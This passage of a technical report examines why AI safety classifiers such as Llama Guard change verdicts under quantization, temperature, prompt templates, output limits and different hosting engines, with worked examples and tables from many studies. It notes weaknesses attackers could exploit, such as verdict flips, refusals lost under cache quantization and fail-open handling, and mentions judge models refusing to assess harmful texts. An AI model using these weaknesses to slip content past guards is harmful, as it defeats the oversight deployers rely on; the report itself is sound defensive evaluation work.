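where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a guard like Llama Guard with a threshold of 0.5, m would be the gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". With any other threshold, one subtracts the gap at which the score equals the threshold.

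If σ = 0.5, a text with a margin of 0.25 is half a standard deviation from the boundary, and its chance of flipping is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. With the same σ, the filing-cabinet question, which has a margin of 0.10, would flip about 42% of the time. The chance falls to Φ(−2), or about 2%, at a margin of 1, and a flip is practically impossible at a margin of 3.

The flip rate for a set of texts therefore depends on how many score near the threshold. If 50 texts out of 1,000 have a margin of 0.25, 100 have a margin of 1 and 850 have a margin of 3, the formula predicts about 18 flips, 15 of them among the first 50 texts. A deployer who moves the threshold to a range where more texts score would see more flips from the same quantized model.

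For reward models, the formula identifies which texts are at risk of flipping but overestimates how many flip. Between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. The predicted flip rate was too high in all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, typically by 20–45%, and Shewale and colleagues couldn't explain why.

For judges, the formula underestimated the share of changed decisions in two of six cases. In the worse case, it predicted that a Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters would change 23.6% of its decisions, but the judge changed 37.6%. Some decisions flipped despite margins of three to five times σ, which would almost never happen under a bell curve. Llama Guard resembles the judges more than the reward models because its margin is also a difference between the logits of two words, so the formula's prediction is not a safe upper limit for such a guard.

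Quantization can change verdicts while barely changing accuracy. Shewale and colleagues quantized a larger judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, by rounding each weight to the nearest grid point. This changed 190 of its 2,985 decisions (6.37%), but accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points because 96 changes corrected mistakes and 94 introduced them.

Flips were rarer in the larger reward models. Rounding to the nearest grid point changed 12.3% of decisions for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model, mainly because the larger model's margins were wider relative to the noise. If guards follow the same pattern, the small ones that companies build for phones need the most careful testing.

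A more accurate rounding method doesn't always preserve more verdicts. In a Llama reward model with 1 billion parameters, GPTQ reproduced the outputs of the layers tested about three times more accurately than rounding to the nearest grid point, but it flipped 9.2% of decisions, compared with 7.0% for rounding to nearest. GPTQ minimizes the error in each layer's output and doesn't take into account which decisions are close.

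People who try to trick a guard may benefit from these flips. In a test with persuasive but wrong answers to math problems, rounding to the nearest grid point raised the smallest reward model's error rate from 5.9% to 10.5%. But the direction of the effect isn't predictable, since NF4 made one family of reward models easier to fool and another harder.

A deployer who can run both versions of a guard should count how many verdicts flip. In Shewale and colleagues' main benchmark, the flip rate on 200 pairs predicted the rate on the remaining pairs with an average error of about one percentage point, compared with 2.35 for the formula. The formula did better when the new pairs came from a different benchmark (errors of 0.6 and 1.1 points, against 3.4 for the measured rate), because it accounts for how many of the new pairs are close calls.

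### Tests of quantized guards

The best-known quantized guard is Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which Meta released in 2024 for use on phones. It has 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and takes up about 440 megabytes, a seventh the size of Llama Guard 3-1B. Meta removed some of the original model's layers, used quantization-aware training, and trained the smaller guard to imitate Llama Guard 3-8B. The quantized model had a better F1 and a lower false positive rate than the full-precision 1B model in English and in five of eight other languages.

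This shows that a 4-bit guard can be good, but not that quantization is harmless. The two models were trained differently, and the 4-bit one may have improved because it was trained to imitate a better guard. A provider that quantizes the full-precision guard after training shouldn't expect the same result.

Newer tests of post-training quantization are closer to what a provider would do. Red Hat AI, which publishes compressed versions of open models, compared three quantized versions of Llama Guard 4 with the original: one with 4-bit weights, one with 8-bit integer weights and activations, and one in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. AART and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests.

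| Version of Llama Guard 4 | Recall on AART | F1 on AdvBench Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6% | 0.964 |
| FP8 | 77.5% | 0.965 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 76.9% | 0.966 |
| 4-bit weights | 76.1% | 0.968 |

Quantizing to 4 bits changed the scores only slightly. Recall fell by 1.5 points on AART and rose slightly on AdvBench. On BeaverTails, which also contains harmless texts, F1 fell from 0.732 to 0.727. The drop on AART means that at least 1.5% of its harmful texts changed verdict, and more did if some newly caught texts offset newly missed ones.

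The evidence for a less favourable result is much weaker. In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) found that Llama Guard 3-8B detected 33 of 100 attacks and its 8-bit version detected 28, and they concluded that quantization is a poor strategy for security. Even if the two versions disagreed on only five attacks, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in 16. Shahin and Alsmadi also asked every model "is this prompt safe or not?" instead of using Llama Guard's usual instructions. They list the original model as using 4.89 gigabytes of memory in a 16-bit format, but 8 billion parameters need about 16 gigabytes in that format, so the model may not have run at the stated precision.

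Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized general-purpose models on 13 datasets, two of which ask the model to recognize toxic or stereotyping text, as a moderator would. Across the datasets, quantization flipped 10–20% of answers when the original model was very uncertain and usually less than 2% when it was confident. Unlike Shewale and colleagues, they found no consistent advantage for larger models.

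### Changes in confidence

Quantization can greatly change a guard's score without changing the label. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 before quantization, and 0.95 and 0.05 afterwards. A system that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would no longer send this one.

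In tests of eight models on nine benchmarks, NF4 increased calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, in 67% of the 72 model-benchmark combinations. A format with no real effect would do so in about half of them by chance, so this suggests a modest tendency.

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found even less of a pattern when they compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Of 80 changes in calibration error, only 11 were clearly different from zero, and six of those were improvements.

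The largest increase in calibration error came from the smallest model, which began to favour "no" after 4-bit quantization. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it answered "yes" 58% of the time before quantization and 19% afterwards, although the right answer was "yes" 62% of the time. Adding a constant to the logit to correct for this eliminated the increase in calibration error. That model was barely better than guessing, so a trained guard should be more stable.

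A similar shift in a guard would make flips more likely in one direction than the other. Suppose σ is again 0.5, but quantization also lowers every logit gap by 0.5. A text that was 1 above the threshold then has a 16% chance of flipping to safe instead of 2%, while a text that was 1 below it has only about a 0.1% chance of flipping to unsafe. Lowering the threshold by the same amount would undo the shift but not the noise. The deployer should therefore refit the threshold on the quantized guard before deciding the guard has become worse.

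The sample texts that GPTQ uses can also affect scores. Yang and colleagues found that a sample with 75% borderline texts best preserved decisions about whether a question had an answer, while other samples worked better for ordinary multiple-choice questions. Two providers could therefore use GPTQ at the same number of bits but produce guards with different scores.

### 8 bits and 4 bits

Hua and colleagues found in their tests that 4-bit quantization changed four to six times as many answers as 8-bit quantization. The 8-bit versions rounded only the weights.

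*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) found a similar difference with GPTQ in five medical and general-purpose models. Quantizing to 8 bits never lowered a multiple-choice test score by more than 1.9% of its original value. At 4 bits, one medical model lost 19.7% on a medical entrance exam, while another lost nothing.

Eight-bit quantization can still make answers unstable when the software rounds activations too. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), a widely used method of this kind, on multiple-choice questions. Rearranging which questions shared a batch changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of answers, compared with at most 0.6% in a 16-bit format. In two of the six models, rearranging the batch changed more answers than quantization did. NF4, which leaves activations in 16 bits, did not have this problem.

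Even when each text had its own scale, the answers still depended on the batch in five of the six models. This is probably because batching slightly changes the activations, even at 16 bits. When an activation is near the midpoint between two grid points, that slight change can make it round the other way, shifting the result by a full step.

The key-value cache can be even more sensitive to quantization. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) counted the harmful requests that a chat model refused at 16 bits but answered when they quantized only the cache. For Qwen-2.5-7B, simulated 8-bit integers turned 0.2% of refusals into answers. On vLLM, one FP8 format changed 7.1% and a coarser one changed 30.3%. All three use 8 bits, but the FP8 formats, like bf16, trade precision for a wider range.

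These are refusals by a chatbot, which reads from the cache for every token it writes. A guard that answers in one token probably depends on the cache less, but its verdicts could still change if the server stores a long policy in a quantized cache and reuses it.

### Quantizing the model that the guard judges

Many studies of quantization and safety quantize the chatbot but not the guard. The quantized chatbot writes different replies, so, as with batching, a different verdict may be correct. These studies measure how quantization changes the chatbot's behaviour, not how reliable a quantized guard is. Abstracts often describe both as the effect of quantization on safety.

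Quantization's effect on chatbot safety varies widely. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of English jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training). Four quantization methods changed this rate by less than one percentage point. With a fifth, SmoothQuant, 99.8% of the answers were invalid. A guard that broke this way would allow nearly every text or block nearly every text, regardless of content.

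Quantization can also make a chatbot less safe while leaving its abilities mostly intact. Twagirayezu and Mitra found that 4-bit quantization cut one Qwen model's refusal rate for harmful medical requests by a relative 17.8%, while its multiple-choice scores fell by at most 1.7%. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) covers 51 pairings of models and quantization settings. For every pair of quality and safety measures, it found a positive relationship in some models and a negative one in others.

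The measured effect of quantization also depends on who or what judges the replies. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after quantization, but a keyword detector catches 80% of the refusals before and 75% after, because the quantized model words them differently. If the detector has no false alarms, the measured refusal rate falls from 48% to 45%. A judge whose error rates are the same at both precisions can make a real change look smaller, but it can't create the appearance of a change when there is none.

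Abbas and colleagues tested this by having several judges assess the same replies. They gave 520 harmful instructions to their eight small models and compared each model's 16-bit and 4-bit versions. Two people labelled a sample of 100 replies, most of them to these instructions, and the researchers used the labels to estimate the true rates.

| What was counted | Judge | Change at 4 bits, in percentage points |
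|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Corrected keyword detector | −4.7 |
| Refusals | WildGuard | −4.2 |
| Refusals | Estimate from human labels | −3.6 |
| "Safe" verdicts | Llama Guard 3-1B | −3.5 |
| Harmful replies | WildGuard | +3.9 |
| Harmful replies | Estimate from human labels | +2.6 |

4-bit quantization made the models less safe overall by every judge's verdicts, but the size of the drop varied between judges. This is partly because they count different things. A model can fail to refuse and still write something useless. The researchers estimate that 2.6 of the 4.7 points in the first row were newly harmful replies, 1.0 were harmless replies that weren't refusals, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed.

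The estimate from human labels is less certain than it looks because it assumes that replies with the same labels from the keyword detector and Llama Guard are equally likely to be harmful, whichever version of the chatbot wrote them. If 4-bit replies were 2.6 points less likely to be harmful within each group of replies with matching labels, the estimated increase would disappear. The human-labeled sample was far too small to rule this out.

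Their original keyword detector was much worse, catching only a third of the refusals in the human-labelled sample, partly because one family of models used curly apostrophes and the detector matched only straight ones. The detector would do better on ordinary replies, because the researchers had deliberately included many such failures in the sample. Twagirayezu and Mitra also counted refusals by keyword, so their 17.8% figure is less certain, although they checked the detector by hand.

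A company that quantizes both its chatbot and its guard can measure the two effects separately. It can save replies from the original and quantized chatbots, then run both the original and quantized guards on all of them. If the two guards give different verdicts on the same reply, the difference comes from the guard. To measure the chatbot's effect, the company can have the original guard and people judge both sets of replies and compare the results.

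## What do sampling settings, prompt templates and output limits change?

Sampling settings, prompt templates and output limits can change more verdicts than rounding does. Sampling makes verdicts partly random, mostly on borderline texts. A different template can also change verdicts on texts that are otherwise easy to classify, because it changes the question the guard answers. A short output limit can do the same by cutting off the output before the verdict.

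### Temperature and top-p

When a guard writes its verdict, the software either takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or samples one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies the softmax function. If only "safe" and "unsafe" matter,

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)),

where the gap is again the difference between the two logits. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and a lower one makes the likelier word even likelier. Nothing can be divided by zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to decode greedily.

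Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 on the filing-cabinet question, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. How often it flags the text depends on the method:

| Method | Share of runs that flag the text |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% |
| One sample at temperature 0.1 | 98.3% |
| One sample at temperature 0.5 | 69.2% |
| One sample at temperature 1 | 60% |
| Majority of three samples at temperature 1 | 64.8% |
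| Majority of 11 samples at temperature 1 | 75.3% |

If each sample has a 60% chance of being "unsafe", a majority vote of three returns "unsafe" 64.8% of the time. That is the chance that all three are "unsafe" (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Adding votes improves consistency slowly when the chance is this close to 50%. Two identical copies of the classifier that each drew one sample at temperature 1 would disagree on this text 48% of the time.

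Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.9, both words stay in the example above. But if "unsafe" had a probability of only 0.05, "safe" alone would exceed 0.9, so "unsafe" would be removed and the guard could never flag the text. Without top-p, it would flag one such text in 20.

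A deployer can avoid sampling the verdict by reading the probability of "unsafe" and applying a threshold. Apart from rounding, a text with a score of 0.6 is always labelled unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 and safe at 0.7, and the deployer can see that the score is close to the threshold. This requires an API that returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities (−0.51 for a probability of 0.6). Without them, the deployer could estimate the score by sampling repeatedly, but even 100 samples would leave a standard error of about five percentage points.

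The software also has to read the probability at the token where the verdict appears. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a guard that writes two line breaks before its verdict. Code that read the first token found almost no probability on either label and reported that the guard blocked nothing, although it blocked almost everything. A simple check is to add the probabilities of the two labels. If the total is well below 1, the code is probably reading the wrong position or the wrong spelling of the label.

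If a request doesn't specify a temperature, the endpoint uses its own default, which may well be 1. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the models that labelled chatbot replies, ran at the API's default of 1.0 because the code set no temperature. Some prompts had produced five identical replies, so any difference between their labels came from the labelling model. It gave mixed labels for nine of 154 such prompts with replies from Qwen 2.5, but for only one of 643 with replies from Llama 3.1. The default temperature probably explains part of this, though Larsen didn't repeat the labelling at temperature zero. Two providers with different defaults could therefore return different verdicts for the same request even if both are working correctly.

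### Repeatability at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes a hosted model's output more consistent but not fully repeatable, because rounding can still vary with server load. Most of the measurements come from general-purpose models that judge other models' answers.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models pick the better of two answers on 29 tasks. Each model made every comparison 50 times at the default temperature of 1 and ten times at temperature zero. The flip rate, meaning the average share of runs that differed from a model's majority verdict, fell from 13.3% at the default to 2.8% at zero for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on seven of the 29 tasks, including one where its verdicts split evenly.

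Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the API. But the protocol also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and GPT-4o-mini tended to choose whichever came first, so the order may have caused some of the flips. Both answers were also good, which made the choices unusually close.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the order fixed. Four judges on Google's cloud platform compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, ten times each, at temperature zero. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of pairs of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 5%, rising to nearly 10% on another benchmark. Because these rates are based on pairs of runs, they aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's. For example, a judge that picks one of two answers 60% of the time has a flip rate of 40% by Yagubyan's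 measure and 48% by Ayyagari's.

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on most comparisons, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. It still picked the same top models in every run because the flips largely cancelled out. Such flips are tolerable in a leaderboard, but they matter more for a guard because it acts on each text separately.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) is the closest of these studies to moderation. It used 12 models as judges, with three prompts each, to give yes-or-no verdicts on 534 items, most of which tested for harmful, illegal or otherwise unwanted content. Each combination of model and prompt ran five times at temperature zero and agreed with itself at least 95.5% of the time. Some smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, were more consistent than GPT-4o. A deployer who uses a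 general-purpose model as a moderator should therefore expect anywhere from almost none to several percent of verdicts to change between identical runs, and needs to measure the rate for the particular model.

Larsen's main results concern refusals by chat models, so they don't show how repeatable a classifier is. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, five times at each temperature. On average, 7.8% of requests received replies with different labels (refusal, partial help or compliance) at temperature zero, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found occasional safety failures in chat models at temperature zero. As with batching, the chatbot's temperature can change the guard's verdict by changing the reply, even if the guard itself decodes greedily.

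### Templates, policies and system messages

The prompt template defines what a guard is asked to judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reproduces two almost identical versions of Llama Guard's instructions, one for assessing the last "User" message and the other for assessing the last "Agent" message. If a customer asks how to break into someone else's filing cabinet and the chatbot declines, "unsafe" is a reasonable verdict under the first version and "safe" under the second. A guard deployed with the wrong version would therefore appear unreliable.

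The chat template also adds special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. Llama Guard 3 and 4 need these tokens. If a server leaves them out, the text still looks normal to a person, but the guard receives it in a format it wasn't trained on.

A guard can also appear to judge the user's request instead of the chatbot's reply when the reply is missing. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) used Llama Guard 3-8B to judge chatbot replies, many of which were empty. The guard labelled 45% of the empty replies unsafe, apparently because it judged the requests. The researchers overrode those verdicts, reasoning that an empty reply can't be unsafe. The same thing could happen in a live system if a bug dropped the chatbot's reply before the guard received it, and the log would then record an unsafe reply that the chatbot never wrote.

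The wording of the question matters even when nothing is missing. Burnat and Davidson asked Llama Guard whether each reply contained unsafe content, and asked a Qwen model whether the chatbot had actually helped with a harmful task in the same reply. Llama Guard flagged some refusals that named the dangerous topic, such as one declining to make a firearm untraceable, while the Qwen model correctly counted them as refusals. For most of the chat models, the two judges agreed little more often than chance would predict. The judges were different models, so the wording doesn't explain all of the disagreement, but their verdicts can differ even when both work as intended.

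A missing policy is harder to notice, because the guard may still return a correctly formatted verdict. The template in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of harm categories and an optional slot for the deployer's own rules. If the shop adds a rule against any advice on bypassing locks but its software fails to fill the slot, the guard will judge the filing-cabinet question by the built-in categories alone and may well label it safe. A guard like gpt-oss-safeguard, which relies on the policy it receives, would have to infer the rules.

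Some systems accept policy settings with every request. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), callers can choose which categories to check and set a threshold between 0 and 1 for each request. Two customers can therefore send the same text to the same endpoint at the same moment and get opposite verdicts, each correct under that customer's settings. To reproduce a verdict, an investigator would need the whole request, including its settings, as well as the text.

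With a general-purpose model, the moderation instructions are often in the system message, a block of text that the developer places before the conversation. If the software drops that message, the model doesn't receive the instructions. It may then answer the customer's question about the cabinet instead of classifying it, and the code that expects "safe" or "unsafe" will find neither.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested how much templates matter for dedicated guards. Five guards each classified 1,445 prompts under seven templates. Six of the templates followed the styles of particular guards, and the seventh was minimal and generic.

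| Guard | Accuracy with its own style | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| Nemotron Safety-8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% |

ShieldGemma's accuracy varied by 20.7 points, and Qwen3Guard's by only one. For Nemotron, the code could not recognize a verdict in 13–21% of the outputs, so part of its variation reflects missing answers. Young concludes that the stable guards understand harm instead of relying on the form of the prompt. But Qwen3Guard's chat template contains the classification instruction. If the test software applied that template, the guard received its usual question every time, which could also explain its stability.

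Another reason for caution about the table is that Llama Guard and Nemotron may not have been running as their developers intended. About 65% of the test prompts were harmful, so flagging every prompt would have scored higher than either guard did with any template. The test also reports only accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual verdicts change.

Rewording a judge's instructions has a similar effect. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and gave it to both judges on ten tasks. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, so some of the closest cases could have changed by chance.

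### Output limits and missing verdicts

The deployer or the endpoint's default limits how many tokens the model may write per request. Most guards that answer directly are unlikely to reach this limit. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3-8B writes about three tokens per verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a reasoning guard that writes about 238 tokens and gives its verdict in the last line. A limit of 128 tokens would cut off that guard's typical answer before the verdict.

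Even a high output limit doesn't guarantee a verdict. In an early test, Ayyagari let Gemini 2.5 Pro write up to 4,096 tokens and asked for the verdict at the end. About 24% of the answers had no readable verdict because the output reached the limit first. Explanations for this task normally take a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari thinks the model got stuck repeating itself, probably because the test allowed it only 128 tokens of internal reasoning, the minimum. The model's default settings would probably avoid the problem.

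Structured output, where the server restricts the model's output to a given format, almost eliminated these failures. The format here was an explanation followed by a field containing "A", "B" or "tie", and at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were then valid. The format doesn't fully explain the improvement, since a model could still repeat itself inside the explanation until it ran out of tokens.

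Putting the verdict first also protects it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" before its evidence, so the system can act without waiting for the rest. But the explanation can then no longer influence the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber's judges did slightly worse on average when they gave the verdict first than when they gave the explanation first, especially the smaller ones.

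Reducing the reasoning effort shortens the answer without cutting it off, but the guard may reach its verdict too soon. Suppose the shop's policy bans advice on bypassing locks, except for customers who have lost the key to their own furniture. A guard that stops reasoning after the first clause would flag the filing-cabinet question, while one that reaches the exception might not. How often this happens is unclear. Na found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of a guard's reasoning and whether its verdict was correct. That suggests many verdicts don't need much reasoning, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same guard reasoned less about the same text, because harder texts may lead to longer reasoning.

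When no verdict arrives, the calling code has to decide what to do. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, but 24% of its verdicts go missing at random. Failing open (letting the text through) and failing closed (blocking it) then produce very different systems:

| | All verdicts arrive | 24% missing, fail open | 24% missing, fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
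| Harmful texts blocked | 90% | 68% | 92% |
| Harmless texts blocked | 1% | 0.8% | 25% |

A deployer whose system failed closed would probably notice the problem quickly, because a quarter of ordinary customers would complain. Failing open produces no complaints and even lowers the false positive rate.

Missing verdicts aren't random, and they may be most common on the texts that matter most. Biskupski and Kleber found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful material. They also had to exclude three OpenAI reasoning models because the API's content filters blocked many of the test texts. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on a set of jailbreak attempts, models with up to 32 billion parameters returned a correctly formatted answer only 74–85% of the time. Code that fails open would let the text through in all these cases, even when the refusal was a sign that something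 was wrong.

These choices can also affect published scores. *CourtGuard* (2026) ran another guard, x-Guard, and searched its output for a label, then for a category code. If x-Guard had written a long educational analysis with neither, the evaluation code counted the input text as safe. Another team could run the same model on the same texts, count those outputs as unsafe, and report different accuracy.

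A deployer can also retry, but a guard running at temperature zero will often fail the same way again. In that case, it makes more sense to raise the token limit, require structured output or send the text to another guard.

### Scores after reasoning

Reading a probability works less well for guards that reason first. Such a guard has usually written out its conclusion before giving a verdict, so the next word is almost certain. Na found in July 2026 that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1.

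The uncertainty remains. Suppose that 60% of the lines of reasoning a guard might write about the filing cabinet end in "unsafe". A single run would still give a score near 1 or near 0. To recover the 0.6, the deployer would have to run the guard many times and average the results, using hundreds of tokens each time. Na estimated how often this matters by having the guard reason about the same inputs several times at a moderate temperature. Two runs gave different verdicts on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of inputs with images.

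Scores this extreme make a threshold hard to tune. Suppose a guard gives a score of almost exactly 1 to 95% of harmful texts and 3% of harmless ones. A deployer who can accept only 1% false alarms has to separate texts whose scores differ only after many decimal places, and those tiny differences may have little to do with how harmful the texts are. When Na set a 1% limit on false alarms for the reasoning guard, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. The same clustering is why Karne and Balaji's threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard was so close to 1. An API that rounded its probabilities to four decimals would make such a threshold unusable.

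Na tested only one reasoning guard and was promoting a competing design, a guard that gives a score in a single pass without generating text. That guard's scores were spread out enough to be useful. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it abstained on the lowest-confidence half of the cases. A deployer could send that half to a reasoning guard or a person, and treat the reasoning guard's answer as a plain yes or no.

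## How much do providers of the same open weights differ?

On general tests, most providers of the same open weights are nearly as accurate as a carefully run reference copy, but the worst are about a fifth less accurate. Wrong settings and software faults seem to cause the largest losses. No published study appears to have run one dedicated safety classifier on several providers, so any estimate for these classifiers has to come from related tests. In one of the most closely related tests, a general-purpose model served in two places gave different fact-checking verdicts on 22% of cases.

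### Different engines on the same machine

An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and computes its output. Providers choose their own engine. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured the effect of that choice alone in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They ran five language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. The GPU, weights, 16-bit precision and prompt template stayed the same across engines. Each engine handled one request at a time and decoded greedily.

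The models were tested on four benchmarks, covering maths, science, factual knowledge and programming. In the median combination of model and benchmark, the best and worst scores were about 3.3 percentage points apart. The science benchmark has only 198 questions, so a 3.3-point gap there is six or seven questions. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It solved 78.5% of school maths problems when run with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama.

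Two hidden defaults explain much of that gap. Prompts for this model begin with a special token that marks the start of the text, and Ollama added a second one even though the researchers had set it not to change the prompt. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. In a separate test, turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

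The extra token also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same maths problems by 8.3 points. Llama Guard 3-8B is built on that model, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), so it may be sensitive to the same fault. However, errors have fewer tokens in which to build up in a one-word verdict than in a worked solution. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no such token.

A repetition penalty could flip a guard's verdict. A common version divides the positive logits of repeated tokens by the penalty, which was 1.1 in Ollama. Suppose "unsafe" has a logit of 20, "safe" has 19, and the engine counts words in the prompt as repeats. If the prompt contains "unsafe" but not "safe", the logit for "unsafe" falls to 18.2 and the verdict becomes safe. If it contains both words, as Llama Guard's instructions do, the logits fall to 18.2 and 17.3 and the verdict stays unsafe.

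Smaller numerical differences remained after the researchers aligned the defaults. For example, LMDeploy picked arbitrarily between tokens with identical logits, while transformers always took the one with the lower token ID. Changing LMDeploy's rule lowered the distilled model's science score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Other numerical changes raised some scores and lowered others.

The scores understate how often individual answers changed. The distilled model answered 27.4% of the maths problems differently on Ollama than on transformers, and some changes that left accuracy exactly the same still altered individual answers. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against this model also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. That figure describes the behaviour of a chatbot, not a safety classifier, but it means that a safety test result from one engine may not hold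 on another.

A self-published report, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026), found a larger difference in refusals but doesn't show that the engine caused it. Llama 3.2 1B refused 50% of jailbreak prompts on both vLLM and TGI, another engine, but more than 92% on Ollama. The Ollama copies also used quantized weights, a different file format and their own chat template. Each setup ran only once, and the software identified refusals by matching phrases. An AI judge agreed with the phrase matching only slightly more than chance would predict. The report suggests the template may be the cause, which would fit the other evidence, but the test didn't isolate it.

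### Live endpoints

Customers usually can't see which engine a hosted endpoint uses. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and their providers, compared hosted copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a maths exam. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported median scores from 36.7% to 93.3%. Microsoft Azure scored 80% because an old version of vLLM ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used medium. Azure fixed this within days, and its score rose to 93.3%.

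A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each endpoint with a reference deployment that the company runs itself. The reference uses the official weights and the developer's recommended settings, and the company publishes the hardware, software version and launch options. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three equally weighted tests:

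| Test | Task | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Calling software tools correctly | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Hard academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 25 (10 at launch) |

The index divides an endpoint's score on each test by the reference's score and averages the three results. On the tool test, for example, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% when the reference scored 37%, which is 59% of the reference. If one of these endpoints matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be 86%.

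Each result has a 95% confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the reference's own score. If the interval contains 100%, Artificial Analysis treats the endpoint as matching the reference. The intervals come from repeating the same questions, so they don't show how well the result would hold for different questions.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 endpoints, ranging from 78% of the reference (Google Vertex) to 104% (Amazon Bedrock). Ten were at 97% or above. Together AI was at 81%, and Groq, Cerebras and Novita were between 90% and 93%.

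The spread was wider in early August, when Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* listed figures from 70% to 101%. Of the 12 endpoints with figures in both listings, 11 scored higher in the later one. Between the two listings, Artificial Analysis corrected two answer keys and updated the scoring model for the long-document test, so these changes may explain part of the rise. The August listing also included two DeepInfra endpoints, one at 97% and a "Turbo" version at 84%, so a provider's name alone doesn't identify a serving setup.

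Artificial Analysis names several causes for the low scores. Providers parse and format tool calls differently. Some endpoints produce far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested effort, and some have shorter context windows (the most text a model can take in), which cut off long documents. For GLM-5.2, another open model, output limits stopped some answers before the model finished reasoning, and the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. For both models, the lowest-scoring endpoints wrote roughly half as many tokens as the reference.

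Quantization probably explains less of the difference between providers for gpt-oss-120b than for many other models. OpenAI released much of the model in a 4-bit format, so even the reference runs it that way. A provider could still lose accuracy by quantizing the remaining parts or the key-value cache.

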